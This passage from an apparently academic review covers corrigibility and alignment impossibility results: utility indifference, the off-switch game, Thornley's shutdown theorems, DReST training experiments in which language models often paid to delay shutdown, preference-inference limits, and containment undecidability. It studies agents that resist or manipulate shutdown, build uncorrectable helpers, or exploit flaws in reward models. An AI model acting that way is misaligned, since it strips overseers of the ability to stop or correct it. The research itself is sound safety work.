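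$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a].$$

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any utility to change the odds of a press. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 10 in both cases, and disabling it is worth 9.5.

### Where indifference fails

An indifferent agent fails the requirement about other agents because it acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to prepare for a shutdown. Suppose it is writing software for the machines on a building site, and making them stop on command would lower its utility by 0.01. It will leave that feature out, however much damage the machines could do after a shutdown, because $f(a)$ offsets that damage in its utility.

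The agent can also violate the requirement not to cause a shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 if the button isn't pressed, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which shuts it down whenever the coin lands tails.

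Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but they found the problem about other agents harder. They did not prove it impossible for a utility function to meet all five requirements. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents agents that are supposed to meet all five and a sixth. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt still wrote in *Human Control* (2023) that no existing algorithm satisfied all of Soares's criteria. The two statements may be compatible, because Carey and Everitt were discussing a broader, informal definition that also requires an agent not to deceive its programmers and to repair broken safety measures. They say a later variant, causal indifference, gives agents a reason to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building incorrigible helpers.

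### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent is certain of its objective. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth $-10$. Acting is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is and decides correctly, the robot does better by leaving the switch to the human, which is worth 7 on average because the human will stop the harmful action.

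If the human chooses wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $7-10e$, so the robot does better to act at once if $e$ exceeds 0.3. A robot that is certain its action is worth 10 has nothing to learn from the human, so any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that the robot must be uncertain for waiting to make sense when the human is not fully rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the exact condition under which the robot should wait, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

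*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can also remove a robot's reason to wait for human approval. Suppose a robot has tested half of the programs it might run, but cannot tell the human which. A tested program is always worth 5. An untested one is worth 5 if it looks fine to the human and $-10$ if it looks suspicious. If the robot always waits, the human will stop every suspicious-looking program, including the tested ones, because such programs are worth $-2.5$ on average. The robot serves the human better by running tested programs without asking.

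The main limit is that the robot must already have the human's good as its goal, so it has to learn what people want from what they do and say. Soares and colleagues had warned in 2015 that uncertainty does not help if the designers misdescribe what the agent should learn. An agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

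### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked what follows if designers fail to give an agent the right goal. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to. A *prospect* here is any mixture of possible futures with their probabilities. The theorems use these premises:

| Premise | Meaning | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
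| Option set independence | The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now | 1 |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | If two futures differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button, it likes them equally | 1 |
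| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent | 1 |
| Better chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y | 1 |
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent likes one at least as much as the other | 2, 3 |
| Pareto indifference | The agent likes two futures equally if it achieves the same at every step and shuts down at the same time | 3 |
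| Patience | The agent will sometimes accept less now in return for more later, and will refuse some trades in the other direction | 3 |

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The agent interferes because doing so makes its preferred outcome more likely and it has no preference against interfering.

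The second theorem shows that agents will rarely lack such a preference. Under completeness, an agent without a preference between two prospects must like them equally, so it will prefer either one if that one is improved even slightly. Suppose an agent finds between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life, and for each length it prefers more facts to fewer. It can like each short life equally to at most one long life, so it must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life.

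The third theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. If an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will also give up finding 50 today to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 tomorrow. Thornley points out that patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Thornley then looked for a premise to drop. An agent that violates backward induction cannot think even one step ahead. Designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but interference takes so many forms that they could not be confident the dislike would cover all of them or be strong enough. Utility indifference violates option set independence and has the problems described above. That left completeness as a candidate.

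### Preferences only between lives of the same length

People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have similarly incomplete preferences about shutdown. They should have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent. "No preference" here means only that the agent chooses at random.

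Real agents can seldom choose how long they will run, but they can influence the probabilities. Thornley therefore adds further premises, mainly that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who decides by tossing a coin would not give anything up to bias it. These premises imply that the agent is *neutral*, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability between shorter and longer runs.

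In the example at the start, disabling the button leaves the agent with $-0.5$ instead of 0 if it shuts down early anyway, and with 9.5 instead of 10 if it does not. Disabling is worse in both cases, so a neutral agent leaves the button alone as long as an early shutdown would still be possible after disabling it. The argument also depends on resistance to shutdown always reducing the agent's payoff. If it did not, neutrality would not forbid resistance.

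Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme for training such agents, called DReST. An agent goes through the same small task many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round $i$, its reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number below 1, $N$ counts the earlier rounds in which it chose the same length of life, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of that length. With $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long life three times in a row has its next reward multiplied by 0.85 for another long life and by 1.17 for a short one. Since it cannot remember what it chose before, its best policy is to pick a length at random each time and then collect as much as it can.

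The first experiments used gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay the end of the round. Thornley and colleagues scored agents on neutrality, where 1 means choosing the shorter and longer rounds equally often, and on usefulness, the share of the available coins an agent collected given the length it chose. DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents with an ordinary reward almost always delayed the end, and scored 0.20 and 0.94.

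*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. In gridworlds not used in training, the DReST networks were 11% to 17% more useful than ordinary networks, perhaps because random choices made them less likely to memorize the training mazes.

The language models chose between written options, such as delivering a better or worse report before an earlier or later shutdown. Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the options had influenced some of their results. A model that always picks the first option appears to choose at random if the order varies. They repeated the experiments, and in October 2026 an update to *Towards shutdownable agents* reported neutrality of 0.65 to 0.88 for four models after DReST training, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. Almost all the randomness remained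 when the order stayed the same.

A harder test asked whether the models would pay to influence the time of shutdown, which they had not practised. In one case, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a late one with a score of 9. It can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 25%, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The average score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, yet a neutral agent would refuse, because it does worse at each length. This table gives the share of answers that paid, including in a second test where the average score rose by only 0.25 to 0.6:

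| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

General randomness does not explain the difference. It could not have pushed two of the models below 50%, and all four still made the sensible choice in more than 90% of cases when influencing shutdown improved the score for at least one length and lowered it for neither. The training moves models toward neutrality but does not make them neutral, since a neutral agent would never give up some of its score to influence shutdown, and in the main test every model did so about two-thirds of the time or more.

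### Exploitation, helpers and lost performance

Incomplete preferences may leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose someone prefers mint ice cream with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. They might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that foresees such losses might complete its preferences to prevent them. Thornley answers that it can instead stick to a plan, such as never accepting anything worse than what it has given up. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes present choices depend on the past. An engineer only needs to know whether agents can learn to do it, and nobody has yet shown that capable agents can when under pressure to perform.

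POST also doesn't guarantee that an agent's helpers will accept shutdown. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a POST agent will build helpers if this looks worthwhile for every length of life, but exact copies would be neutral too, and the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to how much DReST agents give up. Even if delaying shutdown would let an agent collect a thousand times as many coins, it should still choose the earlier shutdown half the time. The usefulness score misses this loss because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in practice, where agents rarely choose directly how long they run. But a neutral agent will also refuse to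 give up anything to run longer, even when its users would want it to.

Thorstad also doubts that the first theorem shows shutdown to be difficult when it matters most. A dog may want to eat something it finds in the street and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may prefer to stop once someone asks, because the request warns it of harm or because it cares about doing what people ask. An agent that cares about people's requests violates the premise that it is indifferent to manipulating the button, but one that only treats the request as a warning can satisfy that premise and still prefer to shut down. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict disaster, but it is less damaging to POST, which is meant as a safeguard in case training has not produced an agent that cares about such requests.

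### Ranked objectives and other rivals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from another impossibility theorem. The theorem is that no single reward function of the usual kind meets all five of Soares's requirements in every environment where an agent can shut down for a reward of 0, tamper with its reward to make it permanently higher, or enter catastrophic states that its reward function wrongly rates as positive.

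Nayebi replaces the single reward with five objectives in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these, with enough weight on deference that the lower objectives combined cannot outweigh it. If the task score ranges from $-10$ to 10, it can change the total by at most 20 times its weight, so deferring must add more than that plus the most the other three lower objectives could add.

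With suitable weights, the agent provably meets the requirements that apply in a single round of a game like the off-switch game. The requirement about other agents does not arise there. But the agent in the theorem waits for approval whenever it can, which could take up a lot of human attention. For longer interactions, including ones in which the agent creates others, Nayebi proves only an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned the five objectives. If an attacker can modify the agent, no algorithm can always determine whether the agent will ever break the rules, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. It remains feasible to check whether the agent breaks them within a fixed number of steps.

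*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining the ideas behind the off-switch game, POST and ranked objectives. (Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one.)

Others try to make agents welcome correction. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest giving an AI system shutdown as its only final goal, so that it does useful work in order to be shut down. The system might instead misbehave to make people shut it down, but they argue that designers can prevent this. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert any goal into one that makes the agent accept updates. The agent acts as if it could refuse a shutdown request without penalty, so it gains nothing by preventing the request, and it complies when the request comes. This method meets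 every requirement except the one about other agents, which it must be extended to meet.

Thornley's theorems redirected part of this research almost at once. The theorems and the proposal to drop completeness both date from 2024, nine years after *Corrigibility*, and utility indifference is older still. Given their other premises, the theorems rule out an agent that has complete preferences, is patient enough to be useful, and is never willing to make a sacrifice to influence its own shutdown.

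## Inferring values from behavior (2018) without assuming rationality

The robot in the off-switch game has to learn what a person wants from what they say and do. People make mistakes, many of them systematic, so the robot also needs to know how their choices relate to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018, that a system cannot work out both from behaviour alone, however long it watches. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not help.

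### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system looks for behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Engineers have used it to teach a computer helicopter aerobatics, and biologists have used it to study animals.

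In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed agent acts optimally, and found that many reward functions still fit its behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

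Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what an agent should do. More observation can remove other ambiguities. If someone always takes the left-hand path to a bakery, an observer could learn whether they like the path or the bakery by watching what they do after the bakery moves. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that observing an agent in several environments also narrows down its possible rewards when its choices are partly random. But all these methods assume the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into actions.

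### Three explanations for choosing cake

Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They described a person as a pair, a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, a rule for what to do in every situation. The observer knows $\pi$ completely and wants to find $R$. Their theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that

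$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The proof takes one line. Let $p$ be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$.

Suppose someone always picks cake over salad. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad |
|---|---|---|
| Picks whatever has the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks whatever has the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Picks cake regardless of the rewards | 0 | 0 |

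Someone who always chooses cake over salad may like cake, may prefer salad but always act against their own wishes, or may have no preference. Watching more meals won't show which explanation is right. Asking won't either, because the policy also covers what the person says, and someone who always acts against their wishes would give the same answer as someone who likes cake. The second explanation is similar to the case of a person who wants to eat less sugar but gives in every time, so it is less absurd than it sounds.

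The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to having two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but an assistant ordering dessert has to choose between the explanations because they imply different dishes. If the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, ordering cake could leave the person 2 worse off. Tossing a coin leaves them 1 worse off on average, whichever dish is right, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 that, in general, an agent that knows nothing about the reward function cannot guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible loss.

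### Why simplicity does not help

A preference for simple explanations is the usual way around the no-free-lunch theorems, so Armstrong and Mindermann tried it here. They measured the complexity $K$ of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also yield the policy, since a program only has to run one on the other. Conversely, turning the policy into a planner that ignores rewards takes just a few more instructions. So for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

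$$K(\text{planner that ignores rewards},\,0)\;\le\;K(\pi)+c_1\;\le\;K(p,R)+c_1+c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The explanation on which the person wants nothing is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The same goes for the explanation on which people want exactly what they do, including every slip. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so simplicity cannot tell a person's values from their opposite.

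The constants are small only if the programming language is reasonable. A language could express the true explanation as a single symbol, but its designer would have to know that explanation first. A language in which "maximize" is shorter than "minimize" would slightly favour rational explanations, but only because of its designer's arbitrary choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone doesn't determine which description is right. The conjecture is plausible but unproved. The main conclusion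 doesn't depend on it, because if the true explanation were as simple as the others, simplicity would still not single it out.

Changing the measure of complexity does not solve the problem. With a penalty for long running times, the planner that ignores rewards still scores as well as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but if the true explanation passes this test, so does its reverse.

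### Stating an assumption openly

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann called these *normative assumptions* and proposed looking for a minimal set that would let a system learn the rest from data.

One such assumption is a limit on how badly people choose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the researcher sets a limit on how much reward each observed person could be losing through their behaviour, and the method keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. If the limit is 0.2, someone who picks cake may prefer salad by at most 0.2. A reward of zero everywhere is still consistent with the limit, and the limit has to come from outside the data.

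Another option is to look at how people reach their decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose. Her call fits both explanations, but her reasoning would distinguish them. However, somebody must first work out which part of her brain represents winning.

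### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner. Their subjects were simulated agents moving around small grids in which some squares carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve kinds of agent: one that planned perfectly, five with a bias such as seeing only a few steps ahead, and a noisy version of each. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred reward function:

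| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned planner, with the true rewards given for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned planner that starts out near-rational | 86.4% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learned planner without a rational starting point | 2.6% |

The last method predicted the agents' actions best. In new grids it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, while no other method exceeded 64%. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. It scored 2.6% for every kind of agent, which suggests that those rewards had nothing to do with the behaviour. The theorem leads us to expect that a method can predict behaviour well and still infer rewards badly.

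Shah and colleagues were also disappointed with the other learned planners, because the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than its flexibility helped. With the perfect agent, an exact planner reached 98.1% and the learned ones about 87%. However, the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all twelve kinds of agent because it failed badly on some of the noisy ones, so flexibility helped when the kind of agent was unknown.

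Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Their method comes close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' test, and it can learn from behaviour that was never an attempt at the task, such as a gesture. It needs many examples of behaviour with known rewards, and the people it is used on must behave like the people in those examples. A laboratory can provide such examples by telling people what to aim for, but nobody has examples in which what people want from their lives is already known.

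### When ambiguity matters

A system may not need the exact reward function if the same action is best under every candidate. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave undecided and when this affects the result. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that under the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the system acts in the environment where it learned. For example, an assistant guiding someone to a bakery can take the left-hand path without knowing whether they like the path or the bread, but it needs to know which if the bakery moves.

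Those results assume that the model of behaviour is correct. Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny error in some parts of the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. One such part is the discount factor, which measures how much a person values later rewards. Suppose someone values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's and can have 9,000 today or 10,000 tomorrow. The two are worth the same to them, so a dislike of waiting worth only 0.5 makes them choose today. An observer who assumes 91% will value tomorrow's reward at 9,100 and conclude that their dislike of waiting is worth more than 100.

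These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate do not show how common they are. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, earlier work by Skalse and Abate showed that someone who assumes noisy rationality can still identify the best action, even if that assumption is wrong, as long as people choose that action more often than any other. The condition holds for careless people but not for the person who gives in to cake every time.

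### The assumption inside feedback training

Bradley–Terry, the choice model that developers usually fit to people's comparisons of responses, can be written with an extra number $\beta$ for how rational the person is:

$$P(\text{choose } y \text{ over } z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

If $\beta$ is large, people almost always choose the response with the higher reward $r$. If $\beta$ is 0, they choose at random, and if it is negative, they tend to choose the one with the lower reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat $\beta$ as fixed. In practice, developers respond to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by setting $\beta$ to a positive value.

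The data cannot supply this answer because they determine only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in reward. If someone chooses cake over salad nine times out of ten, the product is $\ln 9\approx2.2$, which could mean that $\beta=1$ and cake is better by 2.2, or that $\beta=-1$ and salad is better by 2.2. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates a separate $\beta$ for each paid worker, from −1 for a saboteur to 1 for a perfect judge. It fixes the scale of the rewards but not their sign, so someone still has to assume, for instance, that most workers are not saboteurs.

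We can usually assume that $\beta$ is positive, but not that it is the same for every comparison. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can mean either that two responses are equally good or that the difference is hard to notice. Suppose response A is the best and C the worst, but A's advantage is subtle. People prefer A to B 52% of the time, A to C 52% of the time, and B to C 62% of the time. The majority is right in every comparison, but with equal numbers of each, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, because B wins 55% of its comparisons and A only 52%. Xing also proved that comparisons alone are not enough to separate what people value from how much attention they paid. This is worrying for AI safety because people easily overlook the faults in a subtly misleading answer.

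Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence. In one of Xing's case studies, response times showed how large a difference was, which the choices did not. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives less weight to comparisons where people are expected to be unreliable. *From Weights to Words* (2026) proposes letting people read and correct, in ordinary language, what a model has inferred about them. These approaches help if people mean what they say, or if someone can tell when they are unreliable, and both are mild normative assumptions.

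*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated both the preferences and the decision errors of language models from their choices. These estimates predicted further choices better than the assumption that the models had the preferences their designers intended, which is good evidence that the estimates describe the models' behaviour. But Shah and colleagues' best predictor inferred useless rewards, so better predictions aren't enough to show that the estimated preferences are right. How far to trust them still depends on the assumed form of the errors.

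### What training on text adds

Language models also learn from vast amounts of text before they see any comparisons. People often write about what others want and where they go wrong, so a model trained on this text can pick up the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. A language model asked about someone who keeps breaking their diet is unlikely to conclude that the person has no preferences. This is progress on the practical problem, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because writing is also behaviour and developers are assuming that what people write about their wishes is roughly true.

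The assumptions a reward model picks up also depend on the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Two of them, one of each kind, came from the same developer and had been trained on the same comparisons. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the original language models, whose earlier training had settled what the comparisons left open. The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models of their own.

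Reward models make cruder mistakes as well. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models were still biased with respect to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The choice model explains part of this, because it counts anything that sways people as something they value, but it cannot explain all of it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly superficial features of this kind correlate with preferences, and found a correlation of 0.36 for reward models but −0.12 for people, who if anything slightly disliked these features.

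### Aiming at something other than preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are the right target for alignment. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A doctor, similarly, follows professional rules without first working out everything a patient values. The theorem is less important under this approach, because nobody has to recover a complete reward function from behaviour. It is still relevant, because an assistant that follows good standards must work out what a user means by a request and whether the user has made a mistake.

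No method can learn what people value from their behaviour, however much of it there is, without assuming something about how they choose. This theorem redirected research that tried to learn people's biases without making assumptions about them. Within two years, Shah and colleagues had added assumptions and shown what happens without them. The theorem changed other research much less, because inverse reinforcement learning had assumed some form of rationality since 2000 and feedback training had included a choice model from the start.

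## Theorems against alignment in general, 2018 to 2026

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns one way of learning what people want. Other theorems concern alignment as a whole, whatever method developers use. Most of them apply an older result, such as the undecidability of the halting problem, to AI systems, and their conclusions are only as well supported as the premises that connect that result to AI.

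### Ethics without a single ranking

In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley started from impossibility theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A version of a paradox from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates them. Suppose outcome A has 1,000 people with excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100. Outcome A+ has the same 1,000 people and another 99,000 whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1. Outcome B has 100,000 people, each with a welfare of 3.

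Many people would accept three judgments. A+ is at least as good as A, because the extra people are glad to be alive and nobody is worse off. B is better than A+, because its total welfare is higher and equally shared. And A is better than B, because 1,000 excellent lives are better than 100,000 that are barely worth living. These judgments form a cycle much like Condorcet's, so every ranking of the three outcomes contradicts at least one of them.

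Eckersley concluded that an AI system making important decisions about people's lives should not have a single fixed objective. It could instead spread its confidence over several rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the three judgments, so the probabilities the system assigns to each judgment being wrong must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. Eckersley used the impossibility theorems to prove lower bounds of this kind on a system's uncertainty.

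He gave up the premise that the system needs one complete ranking, and Thornley later dropped a similar premise for the shutdown problem. But a system that is uncertain between rankings still has to act. If it scores each outcome under each ranking and picks the outcome with the highest average, it is using a single ranking again. The uncertainty helps only if it changes what the system does, for example by making it ask people when its rankings disagree.

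In 2023, Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy published a survey of impossibility theorems relevant to AI, sorting them into five categories: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Gödel's and Turing's theorems are about deduction. The consensus theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson depends on indistinguishability, because a machine cannot distinguish another machine that has crashed from one that is slow. The no-free-lunch theorems limit induction, the fairness theorems describe trade-offs, and intractability covers tasks that are possible but take too long.

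The survey found that some of the theorems have implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. It also concluded that the deductive theorems rule out a 100% guarantee of security. That is true of any single method meant to work for all programs, but a particular program can have such a guarantee, as seL4 does, under assumptions about the hardware.

### Harm and the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) made a deductive argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that attracted a lot of press attention. They called a superintelligent machine containable if some control program stops it whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it run. The control program must recognize harm in advance, and no procedure can always do this, for the same reason that no procedure can perfectly check whether a program ever divides by zero. A program that runs another program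 and then does something harmful will harm people if and only if the other program stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

The proof is correct. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent machine can run any program and may receive any input. Whether even one such machine will cause harm is then undecidable, because its input could be a program of the kind used in the proof.

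Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that engineers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and that some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. This alone does not answer the argument, because the assumption about superintelligence makes a single machine as unpredictable as all programs together. CSER also points out that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, and this does answer the argument. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose which ones to carry out.

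A machine that runs arbitrary programs can still have proven properties. The seL4 kernel runs whatever software its users load, and the proof that the kernel follows its specification holds regardless of what that software does.

The definition of containment also requires the control program to let every harmless action through. Without this premise, containment is trivial, because the program could block everything. A sound but incomplete checker, like Astrée, blocks less and still lets nothing harmful through. Alfonseca and colleagues doubted that such methods could cope with a system meant to help with epidemics and poverty, and wrote that the best case is a small but positive error rate. They may be right about the practical difficulty, but the theorem allows all of those errors to be false alarms.

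The title of the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which announced the paper, overreads the theorem.

### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accepted the theorem for arbitrary programs but dropped the premise that an AI system could be any program. They assumed that developers already have a judge, a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input, and asked how to guarantee that an AI system satisfies it. They proposed building only systems that always stop.

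An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. If its inputs have $L$ bits, a computer could try all $2^L$ of them and check each output with the judge. Alignment with the judge is therefore decidable, but checking it this way is impractical. There are $2^{800}$, or about $7\times10^{240}$, possible texts of just 100 characters at 8 bits each.

Stopping on every input does not by itself make a program checkable, although the paper sometimes implies that it does. Take any program $p$, and write another that receives a whole number $n$, runs $p$ for $n$ steps, and gives a bad answer if $p$ has stopped by then and a good one otherwise. This second program stops on every input, but its answers are all good exactly when $p$ never stops. A general method for checking such programs for every $n$ would therefore solve the halting problem. The exhaustive check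 also needs a limit on input length, which real systems have.

Melo and colleagues' other proposal is more useful. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it and substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it, so nobody has to verify the network. The guarantee fails if an agent runs in a loop and never produces a final output to judge, so they add a counter that forces the system to stop. They also suggest a goal that loses value over time, which gives an agent a reason to stop but, unlike a counter, does not ensure that it will.

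The filter is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the hard part. Their solution to undecidability assumes that we can already specify what people want.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replied that the restriction to finite, halting machines does not help once a system can change itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepted that an exhaustive search can check any one fixed, finite system. But a self-modifying system may turn into any of infinitely many others, and no algorithm can check a property across all finite systems. This limit follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, again using the halting problem.

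That is more than a developer needs, however. Approving an update requires checking only the next version, not every possible version. Gumbau Mezquita's best objection is that the new version must either wait until the check is finished or act unchecked in the meantime. Waiting solves the problem, but the delay could be a serious drawback if checks are slow.

The paper also states a trilemma, that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable (able to finish in polynomial time). Program verifiers have worked with this trade-off for decades. Astrée is incomplete, for example, and exhaustive search is intractable. For a single finite system, the trilemma depends on the assumption that some problems solvable with polynomial memory cannot be solved in polynomial time (P ≠ PSPACE). Gumbau Mezquita states that this assumption also rules out every subexponential algorithm, but that does not follow.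 The algorithms found for 3-SAT in October 2026 are subexponential, and they left P versus NP open.

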